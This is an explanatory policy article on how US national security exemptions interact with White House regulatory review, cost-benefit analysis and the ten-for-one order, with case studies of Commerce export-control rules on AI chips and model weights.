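# National security exemptions from White House regulatory review and federal rules for frontier AI

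## What is the national security route, and what would it get around?

US federal agencies make binding rules under powers that Congress has given them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the most important of these rules before they take effect. It does so under a 1993 presidential order, *Executive Order #12866*, which later presidents have amended but kept. For the most costly rules, the agency making the rule must also write a regulatory impact analysis, a full study of costs and benefits, following OMB's instructions in Circular A-4.

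Rules on the military and foreign affairs functions of the government are partly exempt from this system. The national security route would use this partial exemption for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agency that wanted developers to test their models for catastrophic dangers, or to report on them, would write the rule as a national security measure instead of a safety regulation, and so skip the review and the cost-benefit study. The idea has some basis in practice, since in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a national security power, to restrict models from the AI company Anthropic.

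### The path of an ordinary rule

Suppose the Commerce Department decided to require safety tests before any company released a frontier model, and took the ordinary route. It would first need a statute authorising the rule. It would then include the planned rule on a list it sends to OIRA, marking whether it considers the rule a "significant regulatory action". OIRA has ten working days to designate as significant a rule that the agency left unmarked. OIRA therefore has the final say on significance, as the Center for Effective Government's *Executive Order 12866*, a summary by a group critical of the office, notes.

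A rule is significant if it may do any one of four things:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or do material harm to the economy, a sector of it, competition, jobs, public health or safety, or certain other interests (section 3(f)(1) of the order);
- conflict seriously with what another agency is doing or planning;
- materially change the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programmes, or the rights of the people who receive them;
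- raise novel legal or policy issues.

A testing rule for frontier AI would almost certainly raise novel issues, so OIRA would review it regardless of its cost. Only rules that meet the first test, the $100 million threshold, need the full impact analysis. That threshold refers to a rule's effects, not just its compliance costs, so an agency that defended its rule by pointing to a trillion-dollar disaster could hardly claim that the rule's effects fell below $100 million.

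For any significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits. That assessment can be short. If the rule falls under section 3(f)(1), the agency must also provide the underlying analysis, quantify costs and benefits as far as feasible, and explain why it prefers its rule to the realistic alternatives. Most rules that OIRA reviews don't require this fuller analysis. Quantified analysis is even rarer across all rules, reviewed or not. In one week of 2026, agencies published 36 proposed and 72 final rules, and 14 rulemakings included some quantified cost-benefit analysis, according to the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026). Still, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) found 345 rules with effects of $100 million or more in the government's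 latest published agenda, up from 243 in spring 2025. It attributed the increase to deregulation, which often requires the same rulemaking process. Specialists dispute where to set the two thresholds, and Graham and Noe (2026) treat which rules deserve review as a separate question from which need a benefit-cost analysis.

OIRA then has 90 days to review the draft. The OMB Director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can also request an extension, on which the order sets no limit. If OIRA objects, it returns the draft with written reasons. If OIRA and the agency can't settle a dispute, it goes to the President or Vice President. The agency may not publish until OIRA finishes its review, waives it or lets the deadline pass.

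After clearance, the agency publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments. The order recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. The agency considers the comments, revises the text and sends the final version to OIRA for a second review. OIRA must finish this review within 45 days if it has already seen the same information and nothing material has changed. Two full reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days, or about eight months, not counting the time for drafting, analysis and reading the comments. OIRA can finish before its deadlines, so 240 days is not a minimum, but it is a fair estimate of the time an agency in a hurry would hope to save.

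After issuing the final rule, the agency must release its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. Companies can then challenge the rule in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make decisions. They might argue that the agency lacked the power to issue the rule, skipped a required step or gave poor reasons.

### What a Circular A-4 analysis contains

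OIRA's short guide for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, divides the analysis into nine steps. The analyst first explains why the rule is needed. The reason is often a market failure, and for frontier AI the natural candidate is that a developer would bear only a fraction of the losses from a catastrophe that its model caused. The analyst then sets the baseline, which is the agency's best forecast of the world without the rule. A baseline for the testing rule would have to include the tests that developers already run voluntarily and those they would probably add over the following years, because the analysis credits a rule only with what it changes.

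The agency then chooses a time horizon and a set of alternatives. At a minimum, it compares its preferred option with a stricter and a laxer one. It should also consider disclosure duties, liability, mandatory insurance, leaving the matter to the states, and doing nothing. For each option it analyses, it estimates costs and benefits in money where it can, in physical units where it can't, and in words where neither is possible. It includes side effects, so if a testing rule delayed useful medical applications of AI, the lost benefits would count as a cost. The agency also discounts later costs and benefits, which lowers their value today.

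The last step is to address uncertainty, which affects every earlier estimate. The agency must document its assumptions, discuss how uncertain its estimates are, and publish enough data for a qualified outsider to reproduce the work. The publication requirement is hard to reconcile with a rule based on classified evidence, such as evidence of a model's usefulness to weapons makers. But the method does not depend entirely on a single total. According to OIRA's guide, when important effects are hard to measure, the estimate of net benefits alone "may be incomplete and misleading".

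The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it on November 9, 2023, and the new text began to apply to proposed rules on March 1, 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Shapiro, in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lists among its changes a lower discount rate, more attention to who gains and who loses, and the counting of worldwide climate effects, and judges that on the whole they made regulation easier to justify. A lower discount rate would have helped justify any rule whose main benefit is averting a disaster decades from now. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 text, and OMB did so in a memorandum of February 12. As of July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda included none from that year on Circular A-4. Economists still argue for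 an update, including Cordes, one of OMB's peer reviewers for the 2023 draft, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

### Three requirements, three exemptions

An agency issuing a rule faces three separate obligations, each with its own exemption, though talk of "exempting" a rule on national security grounds often conflates them. OIRA review comes from a presidential order. Notice and comment, the duty to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, comes from the APA. The newest obligation comes from the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), Executive Order 14192, which requires an agency issuing a new regulation to name at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs.

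| Requirement | Source | Functions outside it | Can a company sue to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA review, with an impact analysis for the costliest rules | Executive Order 12866 | Military and foreign affairs, but not procurement or trade in non-defense goods and services | No |
| Notice and comment | Administrative Procedure Act | Military and foreign affairs | Yes |
| Ten repeals for each new rule | Executive Order 14192 | Military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration | No |

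Only the exemption from the 2025 ten-for-one order uses the words "national security." An official could truthfully call a rule a national security regulation and avoid having to find ten rules to repeal, but still have to send OIRA a draft and hold a public comment period. For example, a rule on exports of civilian computer chips could be exempt from the 2025 order because of its security purpose, but the 1993 order still subjects rules on non-defense exports to OIRA review.

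The two presidential orders also define a rule differently. Executive Order 12866 covers statements of general applicability that an agency intends to have the force of law. The 2025 order also covers guidance documents, memoranda and measures of "particular applicability", which can include an instruction to one company. It prohibits an agency from issuing a rule that is missing from the government's published regulatory agenda unless the OMB Director approves it in writing or a law requires it. A measure that falls under the 2025 order's security exemption is also exempt from this restriction.

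The last column of the table matters most to an agency weighing the risk of wrongly claiming an exemption. Both orders deny private parties any right to enforce them, so if an agency wrongly treats its rule as outside OIRA review, the dispute stays within the executive branch, where the President can settle it. If it wrongly skips notice and comment, a company can ask a court to throw out the rule. The APA also has a good-cause exception, which lets an agency skip public comment when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (quoted by the law firm Hobbs Straus, 2025). An agency facing an urgent AI danger might invoke that exception without claiming that the matter involves foreign affairs, but doing so would not remove OIRA review.

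### Why an agency might want the route

The most likely supporters are officials and safety advocates who believe that an AI catastrophe is plausible and that the ordinary process would weaken or delay a rule against it. Their first reason is that the rule's benefit is hard to quantify. If a rule costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand, its expected benefit is $1 billion a year, ten times its cost. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, the expected benefit is $1 million a year, a hundredth of its cost. Analysts have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them choose between those figures, but they can estimate the cost of engineers and computing time fairly easily. The problem predates AI rules, and OMB (2003) asked the public for advice on how to analyse homeland security rules and emerging risks.

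The text of Executive Order 12866 supports this reason less than its supporters may think. The order requires the agency to make a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, even if measured benefits don't exceed measured costs, and it recognises that some of both are hard to quantify. The risk for supporters is that, in practice, a firm number on one side can outweigh a written description on the other.

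Tax policy offers a partial parallel. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, describes a set of Treasury actions in 2024 against tax avoidance by large partnerships, estimated to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration proposed to reverse one part of them, its analysis counted a saving of $163 million in paperwork and no other material effect, because the method treats tax payments as transfers that cancel out. Leiserson wants tax and benefit rules exempt from the requirement for such analysis, and argues that it delays rules and can create weaknesses for opponents to attack in court. AI rules differ because the method leaves out lost tax revenue by convention, even when the Treasury can measure it well, but should count an averted catastrophe as a benefit, and nobody knows how large that benefit would be.

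The other reason is delay, which people in opposite political camps complain about. *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, complained of "ossification" in rulemaking in an October 2025 memo. The memo shortened the review period only for deregulatory actions, from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. Shapiro thinks this leaves OIRA practically no time to weigh in. A new duty on AI developers would still face the 90-day limit, but a later administration could repeal it under a shorter one if the memo were still in effect.

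There are other ways to avoid OIRA review. Independent commissions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were once exempt, so a President could have avoided review by leaving AI to one of them. A February 2025 amendment ended that option, and the current text of the White House's *Executive Order 12866* covers the commissions, with an exception for monetary policy and a partial one for the Federal Reserve Board. OIRA's Administrator can still waive review of a single rule or exempt a whole category. Tax rules were exempt for most of the past four decades, until the first Trump administration ended that exemption and the second ended it again. But either step needs OIRA's consent. The military and foreign affairs exclusion depends on the subject of the rule, so it is more attractive to an agency that expects OIRA to object.

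## What does Executive Order 12866 exclude as a military or foreign affairs function?

The exclusion is part of a definition. Section 3(d) of Executive Order 12866 limits the word "rule" to binding statements of general applicability, and then removes four kinds of rule from the definition:

- rules that an agency makes by formal rulemaking, a rare procedure that resembles a trial;
- rules that pertain to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", with two exceptions;
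- rules limited to an agency's own organisation, management or personnel;
- any other category that OIRA's Administrator exempts.

The two exceptions are important for AI. Regulations involving procurement or "the import or export of non-defense articles and services" stay under review. This wording is the same in the White House's original order, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993), and in the amended text, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (2025). The February 2025 amendment rewrote the definition of "agency" but not the definition of "rule".

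The order leaves these rules out of its definition of "regulation," which exempts them from other requirements as well as from OIRA review. An agency issuing an excluded rule doesn't have to send OIRA a draft or a cost assessment. The order also doesn't require the agency to list the rule in the government's regulatory agenda or to determine that the benefits justify the costs.

The exclusion's scope depends on how one reads the words "pertain to" and "function of the United States". On a broad reading, a rule pertains to a military function if it helps defend the country, so a rule requiring companies to test whether their AI models could help people make weapons would qualify. On a narrow reading, the government itself must be performing the function, for example by running the armed forces or dealing with other states, so the same rule would not qualify because private companies do the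 testing.

Two later orders support the narrow reading. The 2025 ten-for-one order and its 2017 predecessor both exempt "national security" functions as well as military and foreign affairs functions, and that addition would be unnecessary if the older phrase already covered every security measure. This is only modest evidence of what the 1993 order means, because a different president issued them more than two decades later, and lawyers often add overlapping terms to be safe.

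### Why the trade exception covers commercial AI

Under the trade exception, an agency's controls on AI exports remain subject to review unless the thing exported is a defense article, even if the controls serve foreign policy. The exception would be unnecessary if export rules could never pertain to foreign affairs, because they would then fall outside the exclusion anyway. An agency therefore cannot exclude its controls on non-defense exports by offering stronger evidence of their foreign policy purpose.

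The order doesn't define "non-defense". The nearest legal counterpart is the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and related technology that count as defense articles under arms export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) separately controls exports of civilian goods that have military uses. Commercial AI models fit the civilian category, since companies sell them to the public for writing, programming and research. A rule on exporting them would therefore appear to stay under OIRA review, however serious the danger it addressed. BIS sent OIRA a rule on AI exports in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

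The government could try to change the classification by adding AI models to the Munitions List. That would be plausible for a model built to guide missiles, but much less so for a general-purpose model that also helps students with homework. Listing general-purpose models would also subject ordinary commercial products to all of arms-export law, which is a heavy burden to impose to avoid one review.

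The exclusion permits an agency to skip review but doesn't prevent it from submitting a rule, so an excluded rule might still be reviewed. In October 2026, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, OIRA's public list of pending rules, included a State Department rule on two categories of the Munitions List, one covering missiles and launch vehicles and the other spacecraft. Rules on defense articles should be outside the order, yet State had submitted this one in June. BIS had submitted a rule on space-related exports nine days before that, which may explain State's submission. If State was releasing items from its list for BIS to control, the two rules together would affect non-defense trade. Or State may have wanted, or been told, to clear the rule with the White House.

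### Security rules that go to OIRA

OIRA's lists also help show how agencies treat domestic rules with a security purpose. In late November 2026, *Executive Order Review Search Results* included a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule titled "Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service". The October list included a rule from the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on how critical infrastructure operators must report cyber incidents. Both rules concern threats that are often foreign and impose duties on private companies at home, as a safety rule for AI developers would.

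Rules from the military don't always count as a military function. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from September, includes a rule from the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, on what retired service members and their families pay for health insurance. The department submitted the rule for review even though its subject is clearly connected to the armed forces.

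These examples suggest that agencies and OIRA don't exclude a rule just because it has a security purpose or a military author. The lists can't show how often agencies use the exclusion, though, because they omit rules that agencies never submit. Some agencies may also submit rules they believe are excluded, to avoid a quarrel with the White House.

### Other ways out of review

An agency that can't use the military and foreign affairs exclusion has several alternatives, the simplest of which is not to make a rule. The order covers only statements of general applicability, so it doesn't cover an instruction to a single company, such as an "is-informed letter", in which BIS tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. A rule that applied to every developer that trained a model above a certain size would be general even if only five companies currently qualified.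 Five separate letters to those companies might have the same practical effect and fall outside the definition, but they would not bind a sixth company that crossed the threshold the following month.

Issuing guidance is a less reliable way to avoid review. The order's definition of a rule covers only statements that an agency intends to have the force of law, which seems to leave out advice and voluntary standards. But in practice OIRA also reviews significant guidance, and its October list included several draft guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration.

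The Administrator of OIRA can also waive review of a single planned rule under section 6(a)(3)(A). The agency then doesn't have to submit the draft, the short assessment or the full impact analysis. Unlike an excluded rule, a waived rule is still a "rule" under the order, so the agency should still determine that its benefits justify its costs.

The Administrator can exempt a whole category of rules under section 3(d)(4) and a whole agency under the opening words of section 6. The former exemption for tax rules shows that such an arrangement can last for decades and that later administrations can change it quickly. The Treasury Department's *Tax Regulatory Process* lists an agreement with OMB from 1983, an exchange of letters reaffirming it in 1993, and new agreements in 2018, 2023 and 2025. The 1993 letters were probably necessary because Executive Order 12866 revoked every category exemption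 granted under the orders it replaced. An administration could exempt AI security rules without an act of Congress, and a later administration could end the exemption the same way.

Section 6(a)(3)(D) sets out a procedure for "emergency situations", which the order doesn't define, and for cases where the law obliges an agency to act faster than normal review allows. The agency must notify OIRA as soon as possible and submit the usual documents "to the extent practicable". It still can't publish the rule before clearance, and the only general exception is for cases where the law requires otherwise. An agency that discovered an imminent danger from an AI model would therefore still need OIRA to clear its rule quickly, unless a statute set an earlier deadline.

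### Who decides whether a rule is excluded

The order doesn't name an official to decide whether a rule pertains to a military or foreign affairs function. The agency decides first, when it prepares its list of planned rules for OIRA. If it leaves a rule off the list because it considers the rule excluded, OIRA may learn of it only from another agency or the press. OIRA can then object, and the two would normally settle the question themselves.

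If they can't, only the OMB Director, the head of the agency issuing the rule, or the head of another agency with a significant interest can take the dispute to the President or Vice President under section 7, so a company can't request this review. The Vice President consults a group of White House advisers, including the national security adviser and the President's economic advisers, and must develop recommendations within 60 days. The national security adviser would probably support an agency with a strong security argument, although the economic advisers might see an AI rule differently.

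Courts have no role in this decision, because the order is "intended only to improve the internal management of the Federal Government" (section 10). It is an instruction from the President to subordinates about how to use powers that Congress has given them, and the President can change it or excuse someone from following it. A developer that thought an agency had wrongly skipped OIRA review couldn't win by proving that the rule fell outside section 3(d)(2), but it could still challenge the rule on other grounds, because section 10 preserves judicial review that is otherwise available. Courts interpret similar words in the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption, which has no exception for non-defense trade, but their interpretations don't bind OIRA when it applies the order.

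The exclusion therefore does little for an agency whose plans the White House opposes, because the President can order the agency to submit the rule or drop it, regardless of what section 3(d) means. An agency with the President's support needs the exclusion less, since OIRA can waive review or expect less analysis. OIRA has already done something similar for repeals. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, Jeffrey Clark's October 2025 memo shortened reviews and encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses. The exclusion is most useful when the President has no firm view and the agency expects OIRA's staff to delay or weaken the rule.

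### The national security exemption from the ten-for-one order

On its face, the ten-for-one order's national security exemption is broader than the exclusion in Executive Order 12866, but OMB's guidance makes it much harder to obtain. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, sets two conditions for a national security or homeland security regulation:

- The benefit-cost analysis must show that improved national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit.
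- If the rule is legislative, meaning that it binds the public, OIRA and the agency must agree that it qualifies for the good-cause exception to notice and comment. For guidance and other measures, they must agree that applying the ten-for-one order would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

*Guidance Implementing Executive Order 13771* (Mancini, 2017) had already set the same two conditions for national security rules under the first Trump administration's order, which required two repeals for each new rule. The 2025 version extended them to homeland security.

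An agency that invokes national security to avoid a cost-benefit analysis would therefore need that analysis to prove its claim. The good-cause condition is also hard to meet, because an agency that has already published a proposal and collected comments for 60 days can hardly claim that public comment was impracticable. The exemption therefore suits urgent rules better than carefully prepared ones. Clark also provides for emergencies, including "non-exempt national security matters", but agencies in these cases usually still have to find the ten repeals and only get more time to do so.

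The guidance attaches no such conditions to military and foreign affairs functions, which the ten-for-one order also exempts. An agency would therefore do better to call its rule a foreign affairs measure than a national security measure, if it credibly could. Either way, it should ask OIRA for the exemption in advance, even if the rule isn't subject to review under Executive Order 12866. The guidance also states that Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4 still apply in full.

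The guidance is more lenient than the ten-for-one order in one respect. The order's definition of a rule includes instructions to a single company, but Clark counts an administrative order only if it imposes net costs and works like a significant regulation or significant guidance. A letter to one small exporter would probably not count, but identical letters to every leading AI developer might.

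For a rule against catastrophic risk, the ten-for-one requirement could be a greater obstacle than Circular A-4, because its accounts include only costs and cost savings and leave out the harm a rule prevents, which a Circular A-4 analysis includes. Suppose a testing rule cost developers $100 million a year for ten years. At the guidance's 7 percent discount rate, those costs would be worth about $700 million when the rule began, and the agency would have to find ten repeals that together saved at least as much.

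How strictly OMB would insist on this is uncertain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* reports that the administration's emphasis on ten-for-one has tapered off, and that the White House's recent announcements celebrate individual repeals and broad savings instead of demonstrating compliance. The order also requires the OMB Director to exempt any regulation at the request of the President's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy.

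### Four imagined rules for AI

Four imagined rules show how these provisions would apply together. In each case, assume that a statute gives the agency the power it needs.

If the Commerce Department required every US developer of frontier models to test them for dangerous capabilities before release, OIRA would probably review the rule. The rule would be general, binding and domestic, and private companies would do the testing. Commerce could argue that keeping weapons knowledge from foreign enemies pertains to a military function, but that argument looks weak in practice given the FCC and cyber-incident rules. Commerce would have a better claim if it limited the rule to weapons-related tests that military specialists ran on classified data, because the government would then be performing a military function itself. But the narrower rule would miss accidents and models that escape their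 developers' control, which may be the dangers that most worried the rule's supporters. The original rule's breadth would also make the ten-for-one exemption harder to claim, since Commerce would have to show that security was the primary benefit and not one of several.

A licence requirement for exporting model weights has a much clearer link to foreign affairs. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A rule that kept them from a rival state would be an instrument of foreign policy by almost any definition. It would still go to OIRA, because the weights of a commercial model are a non-defense article. Once the rule was in force, BIS could grant or refuse individual licences without OIRA review, since each decision would concern one applicant, and those decisions would determine how strict the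 rule was.

Quarterly reports to Commerce are a closer case. Developers would tell the department about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. If the government used the reports to plan its defenses, Commerce could say that it was gathering intelligence for a military function, and the companies' part would be minor. The rule on cyber-incident reports is evidence against exclusion, because it also gathers information about threats and its agency still sent it to OIRA. Excluding the rule would also save Commerce little work. If 20 companies each spent $50,000 on every quarterly report, the total would be $4 million a year, far below the $100 million threshold. Unless the reports had much larger indirect effects, OIRA would review the rule only because it was novel, and Commerce would have to write a short assessment instead of a full impact analysis.

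The most military of the four would be a Pentagon regulation requiring AI companies to test any model they sell to the armed forces. But it is also among the clearest cases for review, because the order covers procurement regulations. Even a regulation on buying weapons is covered, since the word "non-defense" applies only to the articles and services in the trade exception. A security purpose doesn't guarantee a quick review. In December 2025 OIRA received a rule under the American Security Drone Act, which restricts federal purchases of certain foreign-made drones. The rule was still pending more than ten months later, although the normal limit is 90 days.

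The Pentagon could avoid this by negotiating the same testing condition into individual contracts, because a term in one contract is not a statement of general applicability. It could start immediately with its largest AI suppliers. The condition would bind only companies that chose to contract with the Pentagon, and only while their contracts lasted.

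## How are export-control rules reviewed in practice?

BIS already uses national security powers to regulate AI technology, so its rules are the best available evidence of how the White House treats a security rule that affects AI companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes BIS to list sensitive goods, software and technology and require a licence to export them. BIS does this by amending the Export Administration Regulations, which exporters must follow.

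### What ECRA exempts

Section 1762 of ECRA, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts functions exercised under the act from most of the APA, except in certain penalty proceedings. The exemption covers section 553, which requires notice and comment, and sections 701 to 706, which let companies challenge agency action in court. BIS can therefore publish a binding rule without first proposing it, and a company can't use the APA to argue in court that BIS gave poor reasons for the rule.

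Section 1762 of ECRA goes further than the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. An agency that uses the APA exemption must be ready to show a judge that its rule really concerns those functions, while BIS only has to show that it acted under ECRA. Section 1762 also removes judicial review under the APA, which the APA exemption leaves in place.

BIS can still face some lawsuits, such as a claim that it violated the Constitution, and it plans for them. In October 2020 it issued a procedure for giving classified evidence privately to a judge reviewing any of its actions under the export regulations.

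Instead of public comment, section 1762 requires the President to notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the regulations and to explain the reasons. The 1979 statute that ECRA replaced, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*, contained the same exemption but followed it with a clause on public participation that section 1762 lacks. BIS still often asks for comments, but usually through an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects their views.

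Section 1762 exempts export-control rules from parts of a statute, but OIRA review comes from a presidential order, Executive Order 12866. The section mentions neither OIRA nor the order, so the exemption doesn't affect that review.

### BIS's standard wording

BIS ends its rules with a numbered list headed "Rulemaking Requirements". In the first item, BIS states that Executive Order 12866 and a later order "direct agencies to assess all costs and benefits of available regulatory alternatives", and says whether the rule is a significant regulatory action. In a later item, it cites section 1762 to explain why there was no notice and comment. In another, it explains that because the law required no public comment, BIS didn't have to write the analysis of effects on small businesses that the Regulatory Flexibility Act would otherwise require. Section 1762 therefore indirectly exempts BIS from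 the small-business analysis, but not from the cost-benefit assessment under Executive Order 12866.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have declared its rules exempt from Executive Order 12866 as a military or foreign affairs function. It used similar reasoning for a different order in *Controls on Exports and Reexports of Water Cannon Systems* (2020), which required licences for exporting riot-control water cannons to most countries, partly to keep them from the Hong Kong police. BIS described the protection of human rights as a foreign affairs function, and on that ground exempted the rule from the first Trump administration's two-for-one order. In the same rule, it applied Executive Order 12866 in the ordinary way and reported that the rule was not significant. That fits the text of the two orders, since only Executive Order 12866 has an exception to its foreign affairs exemption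 that keeps rules on trade in non-defense goods under review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) used a different argument in April of that year, when it tightened licensing for goods that might reach military users in China, Russia or Venezuela. It classified the rule as significant, so OIRA had to review it, but "not economically significant", so no full impact analysis was required. It then claimed the national security exemption from the two-for-one order. OMB's guidance made that exemption conditional on a cost-benefit analysis. BIS met the condition with a short argument that the rule would keep American goods from strengthening the three countries' militaries, and concluded that "the cost-benefit analysis" indicated a security purpose. It gave no dollar figure for costs or benefits, and didn't mention the guidance's good-cause condition. The cost-benefit requirement was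 easy to satisfy when nobody in the executive branch wanted to contest it, although it looks demanding in OMB's guidance.

### Counting forms instead of lost trade

BIS gives some numbers in these lists because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate the time people spend filling in government forms. For the April 2020 rule, BIS put a licence application at 42.5 minutes and the total burden at 31,878 hours. Together, these figures imply about 45,000 applications, so the total describes BIS's whole licensing system and not the effect of the new rule. BIS used the same two figures in its water cannon rule six months later.

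Hours of paperwork are a poor measure of what an export control costs, because they leave out the sales that exporters give up. By this measure, a total ban would appear to cost less than a lenient licensing system. BIS reported receiving only two or three applications a year for the military uses it already controlled, and thought the number was low because companies expected a refusal. When companies don't apply for that reason, the control creates almost no paperwork, even if it prevents many sales.

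In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule restricting firearms exports. Its *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) withdrew nearly all of that rule, citing manufacturers' estimate that the restrictions would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost sales. BIS's own figures for the 2025 changes were much smaller. For example, it expected to receive 250 fewer import certificates, which at one minute each it counted as a saving of four hours. If the manufacturers were right, the 2024 rule was above the threshold for a full impact analysis.

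BIS concluded in 2025 that the 2024 rule had burdened exporters too much relative to its security and foreign policy benefits. It made this judgement without putting a value on the benefits. It had nearly 13,000 comments, of which 399 were unique. The change of administration probably mattered more than the comments, since BIS announced that it was restoring the controls to their state at the end of President Trump's first term.

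### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The main US controls on AI hardware date from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an interim final rule published that October. It required a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and some of the equipment for making them. BIS argued that China could use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. The Federal Register's record marks the rule as significant, which put it in the class that OIRA reviews. The record also lists 49 public comments but no supporting documents, where agencies normally post an impact analysis.

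Two further rules in October 2023 extended the chip controls to more countries. They also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS revised the controls again in April, October and December 2024, and issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

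Five rounds of changes in about 15 months would have been very hard under the ordinary process, in which reviews and comments alone can take 240 days. An interim final rule needs only one 90-day review, so it can save about 150 of those days. ECRA's exemption from notice and comment lets BIS save this time even when OIRA reviews the rule. An agency without a similar statute would save much less time if it were exempt only from OIRA review, because it would still have to propose the rule and answer comments.

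### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's attempt to control where in the world companies could keep the most advanced AI models and the chips for training them. It appeared in the *Federal Register* on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions.

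For chips, the rule expanded the existing controls into a worldwide licence requirement. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could generally avoid this requirement by certifying that they would follow certain conditions. Most other countries could receive small orders without a licence and larger quantities up to a national allocation for 2025 to 2027. They could receive more through data centres that BIS had approved. BIS left its strict rules for China and similar destinations unchanged.

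A new control required a licence to export model weights to any country if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs in training. BIS would refuse applications by default for countries outside the 18 allies, because anyone who stole the weights could copy them and send them anywhere, so a single theft might give a terrorist group permanent use of the model. A company headquartered in an allied country could receive weights without a licence, even at a facility elsewhere, if it protected them properly and kept them out of Macau and the restricted countries.

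BIS exempted any model whose weights the developer had already published. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since an enemy would gain little by stealing a model worse than one it could download. The second exemption would have covered more capable closed models as published models improved.

The rule also gave the United States jurisdiction over weights produced abroad if the developer trained them on certain chips or equipment covered by the export regulations. If an American cloud company trained a controlled model for the US subsidiary of a company based outside the allied countries, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. The control also applied to some deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign people within the United States, but BIS exempted employees of American and allied companies.

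None of this amounted to a domestic safety regime. A US developer could still train a dangerous model in the United States and sell access to it over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access. BIS also required no testing of a model's capabilities before release.

### How BIS justified the Diffusion Rule

In its list of rulemaking requirements, BIS reported that the Diffusion Rule "has been designated a 'significant regulatory action'" under Executive Order 12866. BIS cited section 1762 to exempt the rule from notice and comment, and did not claim the military and foreign affairs exclusion. The rule's control on exporting the weights of commercial models therefore went through the President's review system despite its security purpose, as the order's exception for non-defense trade would suggest.

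BIS didn't state which of the order's four tests of significance the rule met, and put no dollar figure on the rule's costs or benefits in that list. Its only estimate of added burden was 800 more submissions to the government. Even if each took 1.5 hours, the longest time BIS assigned to any of the forms, the total would be 1,200 hours. BIS expected the added burden to fit within paperwork estimates that OMB had already approved.

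That is a very small number for a rule covering worldwide trade in advanced AI chips. Suppose the rule stopped a single sale of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. The seller would lose $300 million in revenue, well above the threshold for a full impact analysis, which a Biden amendment had temporarily raised to $200 million. The country might lose less than that, since the seller might find another customer, but the lost sale would still count as an effect on the economy. It is hard to see how the rule could have stayed below the threshold.

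The government seems to have classified the planned repeal as a smaller matter too. The Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to a spring 2025 agenda entry that lists the repeal as "Other Significant", the priority category for rules that need OIRA review but are not expected to reach the economic threshold. The record also lists 67 comments and, as with the 2022 chip rule, no supporting documents.

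BIS did weigh costs and benefits qualitatively. It argued that large clusters of chips were more dangerous than small orders, that American companies might need to build data centres abroad to stay ahead, and that foreign users would find valuable applications that Americans would miss. It judged that the benefits of letting developers publish model weights "currently outweigh the risks", partly because small companies and safety researchers relied on published weights. ECRA encourages such reasoning, since it treats American technological leadership as a security interest and calls for continuous evaluation of how controls affect that leadership.

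A Circular A-4 analysis would have included more, starting with an estimate of how many chips and models would go abroad without the rule. BIS might also have estimated how much a training threshold ten times higher would save exporters and how many more models it would leave uncontrolled. The analysis could have shown how much trade the government was prepared to give up to reduce the risk of a stolen model causing a disaster, though it couldn't have settled how large that risk was.

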